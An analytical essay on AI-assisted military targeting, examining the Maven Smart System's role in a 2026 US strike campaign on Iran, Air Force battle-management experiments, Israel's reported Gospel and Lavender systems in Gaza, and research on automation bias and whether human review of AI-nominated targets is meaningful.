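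US forces also began with a list of targets. Army Recognition's *U.S. Sustains 500 Daily Air Strikes on Iran* links the later slowdown in strikes partly to the exhaustion of the initial "target banks", after which staffs had to find and verify new targets. This suggests the first day's total depended heavily on work done before the war. Some of that work may have used AI. The Wall Street Journal reports that Israeli intelligence spent years watching hacked traffic cameras in Tehran and listening to officials' communications, and relied increasingly on AI to sort through the material.

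General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said on 8 April that more than 4,000 of the more than 13,000 targets struck were dynamic, according to LatestLY's *US Iran War Over 13000 Targets Struck in Operation Epic Fury*. Staffs knew about the other 9,000 or so early enough to plan for them, though they may have found some of these after the war began. Faster software helps most clearly with dynamic targets, which may move before anyone can attack them. US forces struck about 105 dynamic targets a day.

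### The evidence that AI contributed

There is good evidence that US staffs used AI heavily. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said the campaign "leveraged" MSS to strike its 13,000 targets. In Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*, a Pentagon spokesperson said use of MSS on classified networks rose 89 per cent from one month to the next. Peak daily use of tokens, the fragments of text an LLM reads and writes, rose 4,425 per cent and at one point reached about 20 billion.

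These figures measure activity, and staff can use tokens for summaries, code or supply reports as well as for targets. The Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense examples of what the activity had produced. Pigman (2026) reports in *AI at war* that the Pentagon and Palantir also declined to comment on how the system had performed, but writes that "it can be assumed" that Maven played a central role. No official review that separates AI's contribution from the other causes appears to be public.

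AI could also plausibly add strikes by finding targets that people would have missed. US officers told the Wall Street Journal that human analysts can examine at most 4 per cent of the intelligence their forces typically collect. If software can search the rest, it should find some of those targets. Colonel Yishai Kohn of Israel's defence ministry said that many possible missions never took place because too few people were available to assess the intelligence. Cooper has said that AI tools can reduce processes that took hours or days to seconds, which would help with targets that move.

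Manson told Democracy Now! that the first day's 1,000 targets were "not exclusively down to AI", and told Hendrix that the number "doesn't have to be because of AI".

The official totals are compatible with very different estimates of AI's contribution. If MSS doubled the number of dynamic targets and didn't affect the planned ones, US forces would have struck 11,000 targets without it, and AI would account for about 15 per cent of the total. If MSS multiplied the whole total by ten, AI would account for 90 per cent. The evidence better fits a figure nearer the lower end, because most of the targets were not dynamic and the pace fell when the prepared lists ran out. AI could still have affected the number of staff needed much more than the number of strikes.

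### Comparing with 2003

CSIS calls the first day's 1,000 targets a tenfold increase over what was possible before MSS, which implies an earlier limit of about 100 a day. But Tonya Mosley, presenting NPR's *Fresh Air*, said the first day in Iran was nearly double the scale of the 2003 "shock-and-awe" campaign in Iraq, according to a transcript copied by Stealth Edit Watch. If she was comparing first days, US forces struck more than 500 targets in a day without MSS. CSIS's claim might hold for the number of targets one cell can develop from scratch in a day, but it does not hold for strikes.

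Shyam Sankar, whose company Palantir sells MSS, offers another baseline. He said that 50 to 100 people took six months to plan about 1,000 targets for the 2003 war, whereas one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks during the 2026 Iran war. By his figures, the labour per 1,000 targets fell from 300–600 person-months to about 0.25, a factor of 1,200 to 2,400.

A saving that large is hard to believe for the whole job. In ten eight-hour days, one person has 2.4 minutes for each of 2,000 targets. That might be enough to match targets to weapons, but hardly enough to also gather the intelligence, vet it and estimate civilian harm. Other people or earlier databases, which Sankar leaves out, must have supplied much of that.

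Sankar's figure of 50 to 100 people and Probasco's figure of 2,000 could both be accurate, because they describe different jobs. Sankar describes planning a target list before a war, while the time-critical cell dealt with urgent targets during one. Comparing Probasco's 2,000 staff with Sankar's single planner would suggest an enormous gain that neither account supports.

A fair comparison would give several teams the same recorded sensor data, weapons and deadline, in a test area where the organisers know what every object is. It would count everyone who contributes, including contractors and analysts at other sites. It would record how many targets each team detected, nominated and approved, and also the precision and recall of each team's list, because a team judged only on the number of targets could win by mistaking tankers for launchers and approving them.

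It would be better to compare three teams than two, with one using the older tools, one using MSS with its AI models switched off, and one using MSS with everything on. Stanley says MSS replaced eight or nine separate systems, and people had to move detections between them by hand. Putting those data on one screen could save a lot of time even if no algorithm labelled any images. If only the oldest and newest tools were compared, that saving would be wrongly attributed to AI.

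An exercise like this could measure how much labour AI saves, but not how many of the strikes in Iran depended on it. To find that out, the Pentagon would have to record who or what first proposed each of the 13,000 targets, when, and whether it was already on a list before 28 February. Many of these records may already exist, since MSS reportedly tags each piece of data and lets users trace it. They would not settle every case, because an analyst without the software might have found the same target an hour later.

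## What does faster targeting gain, and where does it stall?

Faster targeting helps most against targets that move. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi crews fired Scud ballistic missiles from mobile launchers and drove away before US forces could attack them. Matthew Fecteau, a US Army lieutenant colonel who works with AI, uses this case in Global Security Review's *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) to argue that AI's most important effect on targeting is the time it saves. If a launcher crew needs 30 minutes to leave, cutting the targeting process from 40 minutes to 25 makes it possible to hit the launcher before it moves. The same cut doesn't help against a crew that leaves in ten minutes.

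### The observe-orient-decide-act loop

The other argument for speed concerns the enemy's decisions. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, described fighting as a loop in which each side observes, orients, decides and acts. Orienting means interpreting the information gathered by observing, using what one already knows and expects. Each action changes the situation, so both sides must then observe again. In *Beyond Targeting*, a July 2026 study for CSET, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say that militaries presume AI will make this loop faster and better.

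Suppose one side takes four hours to complete the loop and its enemy takes ten. At noon the slower side sees that a bridge is intact, and at ten in the evening its missile battery sets off to cross it. By then the faster side has destroyed the bridge, at four, and sent aircraft to watch the detour, at eight. The slower side's staff must now drop a plan that made sense at noon and deal with a stranded battery. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* compares this to a runner lapping a slower one.

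This advantage depends on every step of the loop. A side that observes faster but decides at its old pace just has more observations waiting for a decision. If it doesn't find out what its last strikes did, it starts the next loop with an outdated picture.

### Why faster finding doesn't make strikes equally fast

Suppose a staff needs 6 hours to find a launcher in satellite images and 2 hours to vet it, a weapon takes 1.5 hours to arrive, and assessing the damage takes half an hour, for a total of 10 hours. If software cuts finding to 6 minutes, that step becomes 60 times faster, but the whole process still takes 4.1 hours, so it is only 2.4 times faster. Even instant finding would make it only 2.5 times faster. The steps that have not been sped up limit the total gain, a principle computer engineers call Amdahl's law. Halving the vetting time would now save an hour, ten times as much as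 eliminating the last 6 minutes of finding.

In this example, the weapon used to arrive 9.5 hours after the satellite took the picture and now arrives after 3.6 hours. The staff can now hit a launcher that stays in place for six hours. A launcher that leaves after two hours still escapes, however good the detector is.

The step with the smallest capacity limits the number of strikes per day. Suppose a staff can nominate 5,000 targets a day and vet 1,000, and has 400 weapons available. It can strike at most 400 targets, and fewer if some need two weapons. Software that doubled nominations would not add any strikes. Another 400 weapons could double the total, but above 1,000 weapons, vetting would become the limit.

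The extra nominations can still improve the choice of targets, because a commander with 1,000 vetted targets and 400 weapons can pick the most important ones. But a person or program must first choose which 1,000 of the 5,000 nominations to vet. If that choice is poor, the most important targets may be among the 4,000 that nobody examines.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a real process with the same problem. The joint air tasking cycle, which plans each day's flights, takes 72 hours. Staffs spend 12 hours on objectives, 24 on developing targets, 30 on matching them with weapons and aircraft, and 6 on writing the orders, which go out 12 hours before the flying day begins. Including those last 12 hours, the total would be 84, but planners save 12 by starting to match weapons before target development ends. If software developed the targets instantly, matching could start 12 hours earlier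 still, and the cycle would take 60 hours, which is only 1.2 times faster.

Much of the remaining time goes into arrangements that have little to do with finding targets. An aircraft needs a crew, a suitable weapon and a radio frequency, and often a tanker, an escort and a rescue team on call. One of the study's two authors watched General Tommy Franks, who commanded the 2003 invasion of Iraq, grow frustrated at waiting three or four days to strike targets that had suddenly become urgent, even though his staff had already found them.

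Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think aircraft scheduling is well suited to AI because it resembles the way FedEx or Amazon plans deliveries. They see access to data as the main obstacle, since individual units keep much of the necessary data in their own spreadsheets and slides. They hope for savings as large as the reported cut from 2,000 people to 20 in the 18th Airborne Corps, but they acknowledge that the systems they propose don't exist, so this hope rests on an analogy rather than on results.

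Dynamic targeting avoids the 72-hour wait, but commanders usually reserve only a few aircraft for it. In Iran, US forces still struck about 105 dynamic targets a day, according to General Caine's figures. Commanders can probably assign more aircraft to dynamic targeting when they have many available and the enemy's air defences are too weak to keep them away.

### The Air Force's experiments

The most detailed public comparison of military staffs with and without AI comes from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each experiment, programmers from several companies and the Air Force spend about two weeks in Las Vegas building tools for one kind of decision. The Air Force divides command into 52 such decisions, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. Battle managers, who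 direct aircraft and other forces during an operation, then use the tools in simulated combat. The second and third experiments tested decisions that come after someone has found a target, where faster finding alone doesn't help.

| Experiment | Decision tested | Speed with AI | Quality, as reported by the Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | What to do about a target | 7 times faster | Errors on par with people's |
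| DASH 2, July 2025 | Which weapon to use | About 8 seconds, against 16 minutes | Errors on par with people's; one tool about 70 per cent valid |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | How to carry out a mission | Under 1 minute, against about 19 minutes | Best tool 97 per cent viable; people 48 per cent |

In DASH 1, US and Canadian staff worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. With AI, they handled twice as many problems and produced three times as many valid solutions. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because the AI run came second. Having half the crews start with AI would have separated the effect of AI from that of practice.

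In the Air Force's DASH 2 experiment, software produced far more options than a crew could read. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 options for roughly 20 problems in an hour, according to Henley in the Air Force press release *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. With about 300 options per problem, crews depended on how the software ranked them.

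The figures for its speed differ widely. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, told DefenseScoop that the machines were 16 times faster. According to Major General Robert Claude in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), the software produced 10 options in 8 seconds, while people produced 3 in 16 minutes. By his figures, the software was 120 times faster at delivering a set of options and 400 times faster per option.

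None of these figures includes the time a person needs to check the options, and Claude said that some of the options would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of software that chooses an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. Someone who knows the weapon must catch such a mistake. If checking took one minute per option, the software's ten options would be ready after about 10 minutes and the people's three after 19. The AI-assisted crew would then be about 1.9 times as fast and have seven more options.

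The most striking result came from DASH 3, where the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid" 97 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for people's plans, according to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. But seven teams built tools, so this compares the best of seven tools with the people's overall result.

The conditions also favoured the software. Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the organisers deliberately gave the crews problems outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. Both people and software received about 20 pages of briefing material, much of which the people forgot or misremembered. The company with the best tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and converted the text so that its program could use both. The organisers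 added weather by hand, as events such as airfield closures, so the experiment may not have tested for the cloud mistake that Claude described after DASH 2.

The Air Force graded the plans itself. Henley does not say how the graders defined "viable" or whether they knew which plans came from software. The 97 per cent would be more convincing if outside graders had judged the plans without knowing their source. Even so, the grading probably doesn't explain the whole 49-point gap. Software can keep every missile's range in memory when a stressed crew can't, which should help with unfamiliar problems that involve a lot of data. The result is weaker evidence about work that crews do every day with systems they know. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating such plans is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

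In May 2026 the Air Force connected tools for all three decisions in a larger experiment called MASH. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) quotes Captain Adam Sochia as saying that his team could now complete five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier. His team had also had a week's practice, and the participants were evaluating the tools they used, with the developers sitting behind them.

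Connecting tools can also compound their errors. If three tools are each right 90 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, all three are right only 73 per cent of the time. At 97 per cent each, all three are right 91 per cent of the time. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund described only "initial trends" towards faster decisions, and the Air Force was still analysing the MASH data at the time.

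In the latest DASH, held in July 2026, software from the Air Force Research Laboratory measured the runs with and without AI as they happened. This should make the comparison more consistent, although the laboratory also helped lead the experiment. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no results.

### Munitions and damage assessment

Artillery units that receive targets faster also run out of ammunition sooner. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that units report what they have, what they have fired and what they will need over the next 24 to 72 hours, and that these reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. Planners then write the orders by hand and look for trucks, crews and safe routes. The Maven Smart System already holds the list of upcoming targets, so it could help predict which battery will run short. Mikolic-Torreira and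 Probasco propose adding data on ammunition stocks and transport, along with a live route map.

This could get shells to the right guns in time, but it wouldn't increase the total stock. A force with 4,000 missiles can fire 400 a day for ten days or 200 a day for twenty. Unless factories replace them quickly, faster targeting makes strikes happen earlier but doesn't add any. Striking earlier helps a lot if the enemy's launchers would otherwise have fired in the second ten days. But if the war lasts for months, the force may have no missiles left for targets that appear later.

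Damage assessment affects how long the stock of weapons lasts. Suppose a force fires one weapon at each of 400 targets, and each weapon has an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target. About 80 targets will survive. If the staff know which ones, they can attack them again with about 80 more weapons. Otherwise they must attack all 400 again or leave the survivors working. Good assessment could therefore save about 320 weapons.

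To assess a strike, someone has to point a satellite or drone at the site again, which takes it away from the search for new targets. The image may still be inconclusive, since a collapsed roof doesn't show whether the equipment underneath still works. If a staff strikes 400 targets a day but can assess only 250, the backlog grows by 150 a day and reaches 1,500 after ten days. Some of those targets may go back on the target list even though they are already destroyed. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think that language models could speed up the processing of damage assessments and aircrews' mission reports. That would help if the backlog comes from slow paperwork, but not if there are too few drones to look at the sites again.

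### Target counts and winning

Critics of target counts object that striking many targets does not necessarily win a war. A government may want to stop missile launches or force its enemy to accept terms, and the number of objects destroyed measures neither. If the enemy has 1,000 trucks but only 40 trained launch crews, destroying 300 trucks may not prevent a single launch. Fecteau says that algorithms alone cannot settle whether to strike a target, because the decision is partly political and strategic. Jules Hurst, in an article in a Modern War Institute collection, calls AI a tool that can form part of a strategy but can't replace one. High volume may even make the problem worse if staffs strike what the software finds easily, such as tanks in the open, and neglect a hidden headquarters that matters more.

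Defenders of speed can reply that a fast enough pace disorganises an enemy in a way that the total number of targets hit doesn't reflect. If the enemy can repair 50 radars a day, an attacker who disables 40 a day will never get ahead, but one who disables 100 a day will. Speed also preserves surprise. An attacker who strikes one of 20 command posts each night gives the other 19 time to move after the first attack. If the attacker hits all 20 in one night, the units those posts control may have no orders just when they need new ones, as Boyd's loop predicts.

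This reply is sound, but it justifies a fast pace only against targets the enemy needs in order to recover or make decisions. The attacker must also exploit the confusion before it passes. An enemy who expects such an attack can prepare by letting local commanders act without new orders.

Speed can also disorganise the side that uses it. Hughes (2020), in *Fog, Friction, and Thinking Machines*, argued that AI would make war more confusing for the people fighting it, because having less time leads them to make hasty decisions on ambiguous warnings. Hughes, a US Air Force pilot, pointed to American Patriot batteries that fired on friendly forces in 2003 and to the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Both are air-defence cases, in which the crews believed they were under attack and could not set their own pace. Staff planning strikes on buildings usually can, so the comparison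 applies better to hurried attacks on mobile launchers than to strikes from a prepared list.

The count of 13,000 targets in Iran does not settle this dispute. According to the BBC's sources, US operations against Iran were still under way around the start of October 2026, about six months after that count ended. Judging whether the pace itself helped would require data on how quickly Iran's missile launches fell, how long its commanders were out of contact with their units, and how much damage it repaired between strikes.

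## How much can people check when there are hundreds of targets a day?

US Army leaders hoped for 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. At that pace, a cell of 20 people has 72 seconds for each decision if one person reviews it, or 36 seconds per reviewer if two people must agree. A 30-minute review might cover the original image, a second source and the risk to nearby civilians, but the same cell could finish only 40 of these reviews an hour, with one person on each.

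A headquarters could keep up the pace without shortening the check if it had more staff. Doing 1,000 half-hour reviews a day would take 500 person-hours, or 50 people working ten-hour shifts. The table shows how many people would be needed for other daily totals and for a five-minute check, rounded up.

| Targets a day | Reviewers needed at 5 minutes each | Reviewers needed at 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
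| 105 (dynamic targets in Iran, average) | 1 | 6 |
| 342 (all targets in Iran, average) | 3 | 18 |
| 1,000 (first day in Iran) | 9 | 50 |
| 5,000 (highest reported capacity of the Maven Smart System) | 42 | 250 |

A headquarters running an air war can probably find 18 reviewers. It would need more in practice, because reviewers also spend time on targets they reject. If they rejected half of all nominations and two people checked each one, 342 strikes a day would take about 70 reviewers. That is still feasible, so the average pace in Iran doesn't rule out careful checks, though it doesn't show that anyone made them.

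Urgent targets are harder to staff for because they arrive in bursts. The 105 dynamic targets a day in Iran average one every 14 minutes, but a single satellite pass might show 30 possible launchers at once. Six reviewers, each taking half an hour per launcher, would need two and a half hours to check them all. By then many of the launchers would have left. The staff would have to call in more reviewers, shorten the check or let some launchers go.

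### Why strike rates don't reveal review times

Dividing a staff's working hours on the day of the strikes by the number of strikes gives the review time per target only if the staff did all its reviewing that day. Analysts probably did much of the work on Iran's fixed sites earlier. Ten analysts work about 34,000 hours in two years, enough for 34 hours on each of 1,000 targets. So 1,000 strikes in a day from such a list could have had more checking than 100 strikes in a day on newly found trucks.

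Someone must still confirm on the day of the strike that a building's use hasn't changed since the analysts looked at it. To learn how long that check took in the Iran campaign, an outsider would need records of when each reviewer opened and closed each target's folder, and no such records appear to be public.

### Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy

The most detailed public account of review times concerns Israel's war in Gaza. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) had been trying to enlarge their target lists for years. In 2019 Aviv Kochavi, then chief of staff, created a targets division to find targets faster, according to Nadibaidze and colleagues. During the fighting of May 2021, which IDF representatives called the first AI war, the military used a system called Gospel to recommend targets, another to warn troops of attacks and a third to map tunnels. A fourth, Fire Factory, helped staffs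 plan air strikes quickly, according to IEMed (2025), a Mediterranean research institute. In December 2022 Kochavi said the division was identifying as many targets in a month as it previously had in a year.

After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, the IDF reportedly used three systems to produce targets in Gaza. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) marks buildings and other structures, while Lavender marks people. Fortune (2024) reported that Lavender scores residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Where's Daddy tracks people already on the target list and alerts the military when they enter their homes. Democracy Now! describes it as designed to help the military attack people at home at night, with their families.

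Two of these systems could be used on the same man. Lavender gives him a high score, an officer accepts it, and Where's Daddy later sends an alert that he is home. If the officer was wrong about him, the alert doesn't correct the mistake, because it shows only his location. It also puts officers under time pressure, because he may go out again. The estimate of civilian harm matters more too, because his family may be in the house.

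Gospel's output goes to an intelligence researcher. NE Herald's *Lavender and Gospel* quotes the IDF as saying the goal was "a complete match" between the machine's recommendation and the researcher's identification. A high match rate is evidence of accuracy only if the researcher identified the target independently, rather than reading the recommendation and agreeing with it.

The IDF said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or about 430 a day. By mid-December 2023 the total had passed 22,000, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). An Israeli colonel told the Jerusalem Post that AI had for the first time let the military assemble new targets faster than it attacked them. The IDF could then have used the surplus to be more selective.

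### The 20-second approvals

The journalist Yuval Abraham described Lavender in April 2024 in two Israeli publications, +972 Magazine and Local Call. His account relies on six unnamed intelligence officers, as The Conversation notes. The publications shared their material with the Guardian, so its report and his rest largely on the same evidence.

According to Longreads (2024), early in the war the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to examine the machine's reasons or the raw intelligence. Officers normally spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, only to make sure the target was male. One officer told the Guardian that he spent 20 seconds on each target "at this stage", did dozens a day, and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval", as quoted in Davis Vanguard's *Automated Warfare Raises Alarms Over AI-Driven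 Targeting in Gaza* (2025).

Orders and pressure from above are a more likely reason he was so quick than the number of targets. Sixty targets at 20 seconds each take 20 minutes, which leaves most of a shift free unless he had other duties. Before the war, several officers would discuss a proposed target and a legal adviser would sign it off, according to the Guardian interviews in Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*. After 7 October, one source said, superiors shouted at them to "bring us more targets".

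Longer checks would have taken far more labor but were possible. Lavender listed as many as 37,000 people at its peak. Reviewing each person for 20 seconds would take about 206 person-hours, while half an hour each would take 18,500. Fifty reviewers working ten-hour shifts could have finished the half-hour reviews in 37 days.

The officer said "at this stage," so there may have been other checks, such as an estimate of civilian harm before the strike. It is unclear how thorough any such checks were, or how many of the 37,000 people the military approved for attack.

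Abraham's sources also said that Lavender was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. Ynetnews reports that the military approved wide use of the system after a random sample showed 90 per cent accuracy. This figure seems to measure precision, meaning that about one in ten of the people Lavender marked did not belong on the list. Lavender sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to a militant group. If the checkers counted them as operatives, more than 10 per cent of the people on the list were civilians. An officer who confirms only that a target is male can't catch a man the system marked by mistake.

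Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. If so, a reviewer would have needed other evidence about the person, however long they spent on Lavender's score.

### What the Israeli military says

In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom forces could attack. IDF directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions. Commanders must also weigh the military advantage and the expected civilian harm for each target individually. The IDF denied having any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

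The IDF (2024) addressed the reports again in June, objecting that they relied on unidentified sources. It said that being listed in the Lavender database was not enough by itself to identify someone as a target. According to the NZ Herald, it later told the Washington Post that its tools had, if anything, reduced civilian harm and made a human-led process more accurate. An intelligence official told the Post that an officer must sign off on every recommendation.

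Some of this is compatible with what the officers described, because the IDF sets out what its directives require and the officers say what they did. A 20-second glance followed by a signature would satisfy the rule that an officer must sign off, but hardly the rule that analysts must examine each target independently. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) points out that the IDF doesn't appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The two sides do contradict each other on what Lavender is, because a score for how likely someone is to be a militant is a prediction about that person.

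Sir David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, warned against jumping to conclusions when Israel had given no independent access to its systems. He told The National (2024) that if things were going wrong, it was because people had set the wrong rules, not because the machines were malfunctioning. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, who study how soldiers use AI, similarly say in a footnote to a 2026 paper that the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect", and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels its commanders accepted. They cite the Washington Post but don't explain which part of the officers' account it disproves. Commanders could have both accepted a low confidence level and allowed only brief checks.

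RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* acknowledges that nobody can fully verify the reports without access to the systems, but concludes that Israel used AI more for speed than for accuracy. The evidence supports, with some confidence, the narrower claim that several officers who used Lavender regarded their own review as a formality. It doesn't show how common such reviews were or what other checks followed.

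### The targeter who clicked "accept"

Katrina Manson describes a similar case in the US Army, where an artillery targeter distrusted the software at first but came round to it. According to GZERO Media, he found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little idea why the software had flagged them.

If the software is right 95 times in 100, a careful reviewer will accept about 95 of its targets, so accepting target after target isn't necessarily careless. To judge whether the targeter in Manson's anecdote was careful, we would need to know how they handled the software's mistakes, which the anecdote doesn't include. An experimenter can test how people handle mistakes by deliberately giving them some wrong advice.

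### The West Point experiment

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave this test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had taken it in 2022. The members of the public were all 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy by comparing the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail with a guide. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and a limit of ten or seven seconds. After answering, they usually received a recommendation from an adviser that the experimenters described as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The recommendation was right or wrong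 at random, and participants could keep their answer or switch. In a control condition, they received no advice.

Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias in the five easier rounds, where participants could still see enough to work out the right answer. They counted a case each time someone switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting correct advice.

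| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all counted trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of trials where it was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, as a share of all counted trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The adjusted estimates account for age, sex, practice results, knowledge of AI and trust in it. Their 95 per cent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 for the public, don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of cases when told the adviser was well tested and 4.6 per cent when told it was not, while the public switched about equally often in both.

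Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training, which includes the use of AI, may explain the cadets' better results, but they don't claim to have proved it. The academy selects its students, and the cadets were far better at recognising the aircraft before they received any advice. The public scored 52 per cent in practice, barely better than guessing. Adjusting for such differences helps, but only an experiment that trained some cadets and not others could isolate the effect of the training.

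The reported rates of rejecting good advice, 44 and 45 per cent, may greatly overstate distrust. Kahn and colleagues say they examined cases where the AI contradicted a participant's first answer. But the 236 cadets each did five easier rounds, with AI advice in about 44 per cent of them, which makes about 519 trials with AI advice of any kind. They count 516, so they seem to include trials in which a cadet was already right and the AI agreed, where keeping the answer isn't a rejection. If so, the paper's finding that people reject good advice more often than they follow bad advice may not hold.

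Rejecting a system's correct output can also be deadly. When the USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, its crew was under extreme stress and had rejected the Aegis combat system's correct identification of the plane as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues.

### How far the results carry over to war

The cadets gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, but in the Maven Smart System, the yellow box is already around the truck when the analyst first looks. The analyst has no independent opinion to compare with the label, so the experiment may underestimate automation bias in real targeting.

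The experiment's AI was also wrong about half the time, far more often than any system a military would knowingly use. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. A targeter who has accepted 200 correct labels in a row has good reason to trust the next one without looking closely. Ten rounds in a survey of about 12 minutes can't reproduce that trust or the fatigue of a long shift. The test also didn't measure errors of omission, such as overlooking a launcher because the software didn't flag it.

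Other differences might help serving analysts do better than the cadets. Analysts can have more than ten seconds to decide, and they can check other sensors and ask colleagues. They also know that a mistake could kill someone, whereas the cadets were taking part for bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of the course total. In an earlier survey of 9,000 adults, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) found that automation bias varied with experience of AI in a pattern resembling the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are the most overconfident. Experienced staff might therefore do better than new users.

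The most useful finding for war is probably that susceptibility differs between groups, because militaries may then be able to reduce it. The exact rates, 8 and 18 per cent, are specific to a game about aircraft shapes. Good training won't help if the orders are bad. Kahn and colleagues note that procedures telling staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants can cause harm even when no individual is biased. If Abraham's sources are right, this is closer to what happened with Lavender, because the army had told its officers they didn't need to check.

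### Dorsey and Bo on software that only informs

In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, the legal scholars Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue that decision-support systems now help to identify, select and nominate targets, which are central parts of the decision to attack. They reject the common military description of these systems as tools that add to human judgement without influencing it. By the time an officer is asked to approve a target, the software may have limited the officer's choices, or even shut people out of decisions that matter legally. Speed, system errors and cognitive biases can then weaken the oversight that remains.

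Suppose the software nominates 20 of the 400 vehicles in a district as launchers. An analyst working alone would have to ask which of the 400 are military, but the software's list changes the question to whether there is any reason to refuse these 20. The screen shows the evidence that led the software to choose them and leaves out the other 380 vehicles. The analyst can approve a target with a click but may have to explain a refusal.

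Checking is harder when software combines several tasks. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, Arthur Holland Michel's study for the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes how a complex system can merge several analyses into one output. If software identifies the vehicle, assesses the threat and chooses the weapon, people lose the chance to notice a mistake at each step. The user can only approve or refuse the whole plan, and the choice comes down to whether to trust the system. Holland Michel calls this the "rubber stamp" trap.

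Human staffs have always narrowed the list of targets for commanders too. A general in 1991 chose from a list that junior officers had prepared and never saw what they had left out. But the general could ask an officer why a truck was on the list, and different officers made different mistakes. It may be impossible to get the real reasons for a model's choice, and the model repeats the same mistake wherever the same kind of truck appears.

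Dorsey and Bo use the reported Israeli systems as their case study, so that part of their argument depends on how reliable the reporting is. Researchers could test their more general claim by giving some reviewers the software's nominations, having others build a list from the raw data, and comparing how many civilian objects each group approved. Nobody appears to have published such a test with working targeting staffs.

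### More time for hard cases, or more targets

The opposing view is that AI gives people time to think. Admiral Cooper said AI tools help leaders "cut through the noise" and make smarter decisions, according to CNA's *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military ‘kill chains’*. The ICRC is cautious about these systems but agrees they may help commanders assess all the available information, as the law requires.

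Software could give analysts much more time to check each target. Drew Cukor's people in Project Maven had 3 per cent of their time for analysis, or 18 minutes of a ten-hour shift. If software did enough of the data gathering to free five hours for analysis, an analyst with ten targets a shift could give each one 30 minutes instead of about two. With 100 targets, each would get three minutes, and with 1,000, each would get 18 seconds. The same software can therefore lead to better or worse checks, depending on whether the commander uses the saved time to check targets or to add more.

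Staffs could also spend more time on difficult targets. If 900 of 1,000 targets are simple and get five minutes each, and 100 difficult ones get two hours each, the total is 275 person-hours. Giving every target half an hour would take 500, and the difficult ones would get a quarter of the time. But this approach depends on identifying the difficult targets correctly. Sorting them by the software's confidence would have the same flaw as the controller proposed at the US Army War College, because mistakes made with high confidence would get the shortest check.

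Defenders add that commanders remain responsible for every strike, however the target list was made. The ICRC agrees that people cannot transfer legal responsibility to a machine, but it warns that these systems may make individual criminal responsibility harder to enforce. Responsibility also doesn't give a commander more information. An officer who signs 400 approvals a day is responsible for all of them, including those he or she had no time to read. According to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026), witnesses argued to Congress in September 2026 that a person who presses an approval button doesn't necessarily have control, because that person may lack the information, time or ability to challenge the recommendation.

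### What a reviewer needs

The ICRC says that users must be able to understand and challenge a system's output, compare it with another source, and disregard it if necessary, and that they need enough time to deliberate. A check that meets these conditions could lead the reviewer to reject a target. If the reviewer can't see the evidence or can't refuse, approval is only a formality.

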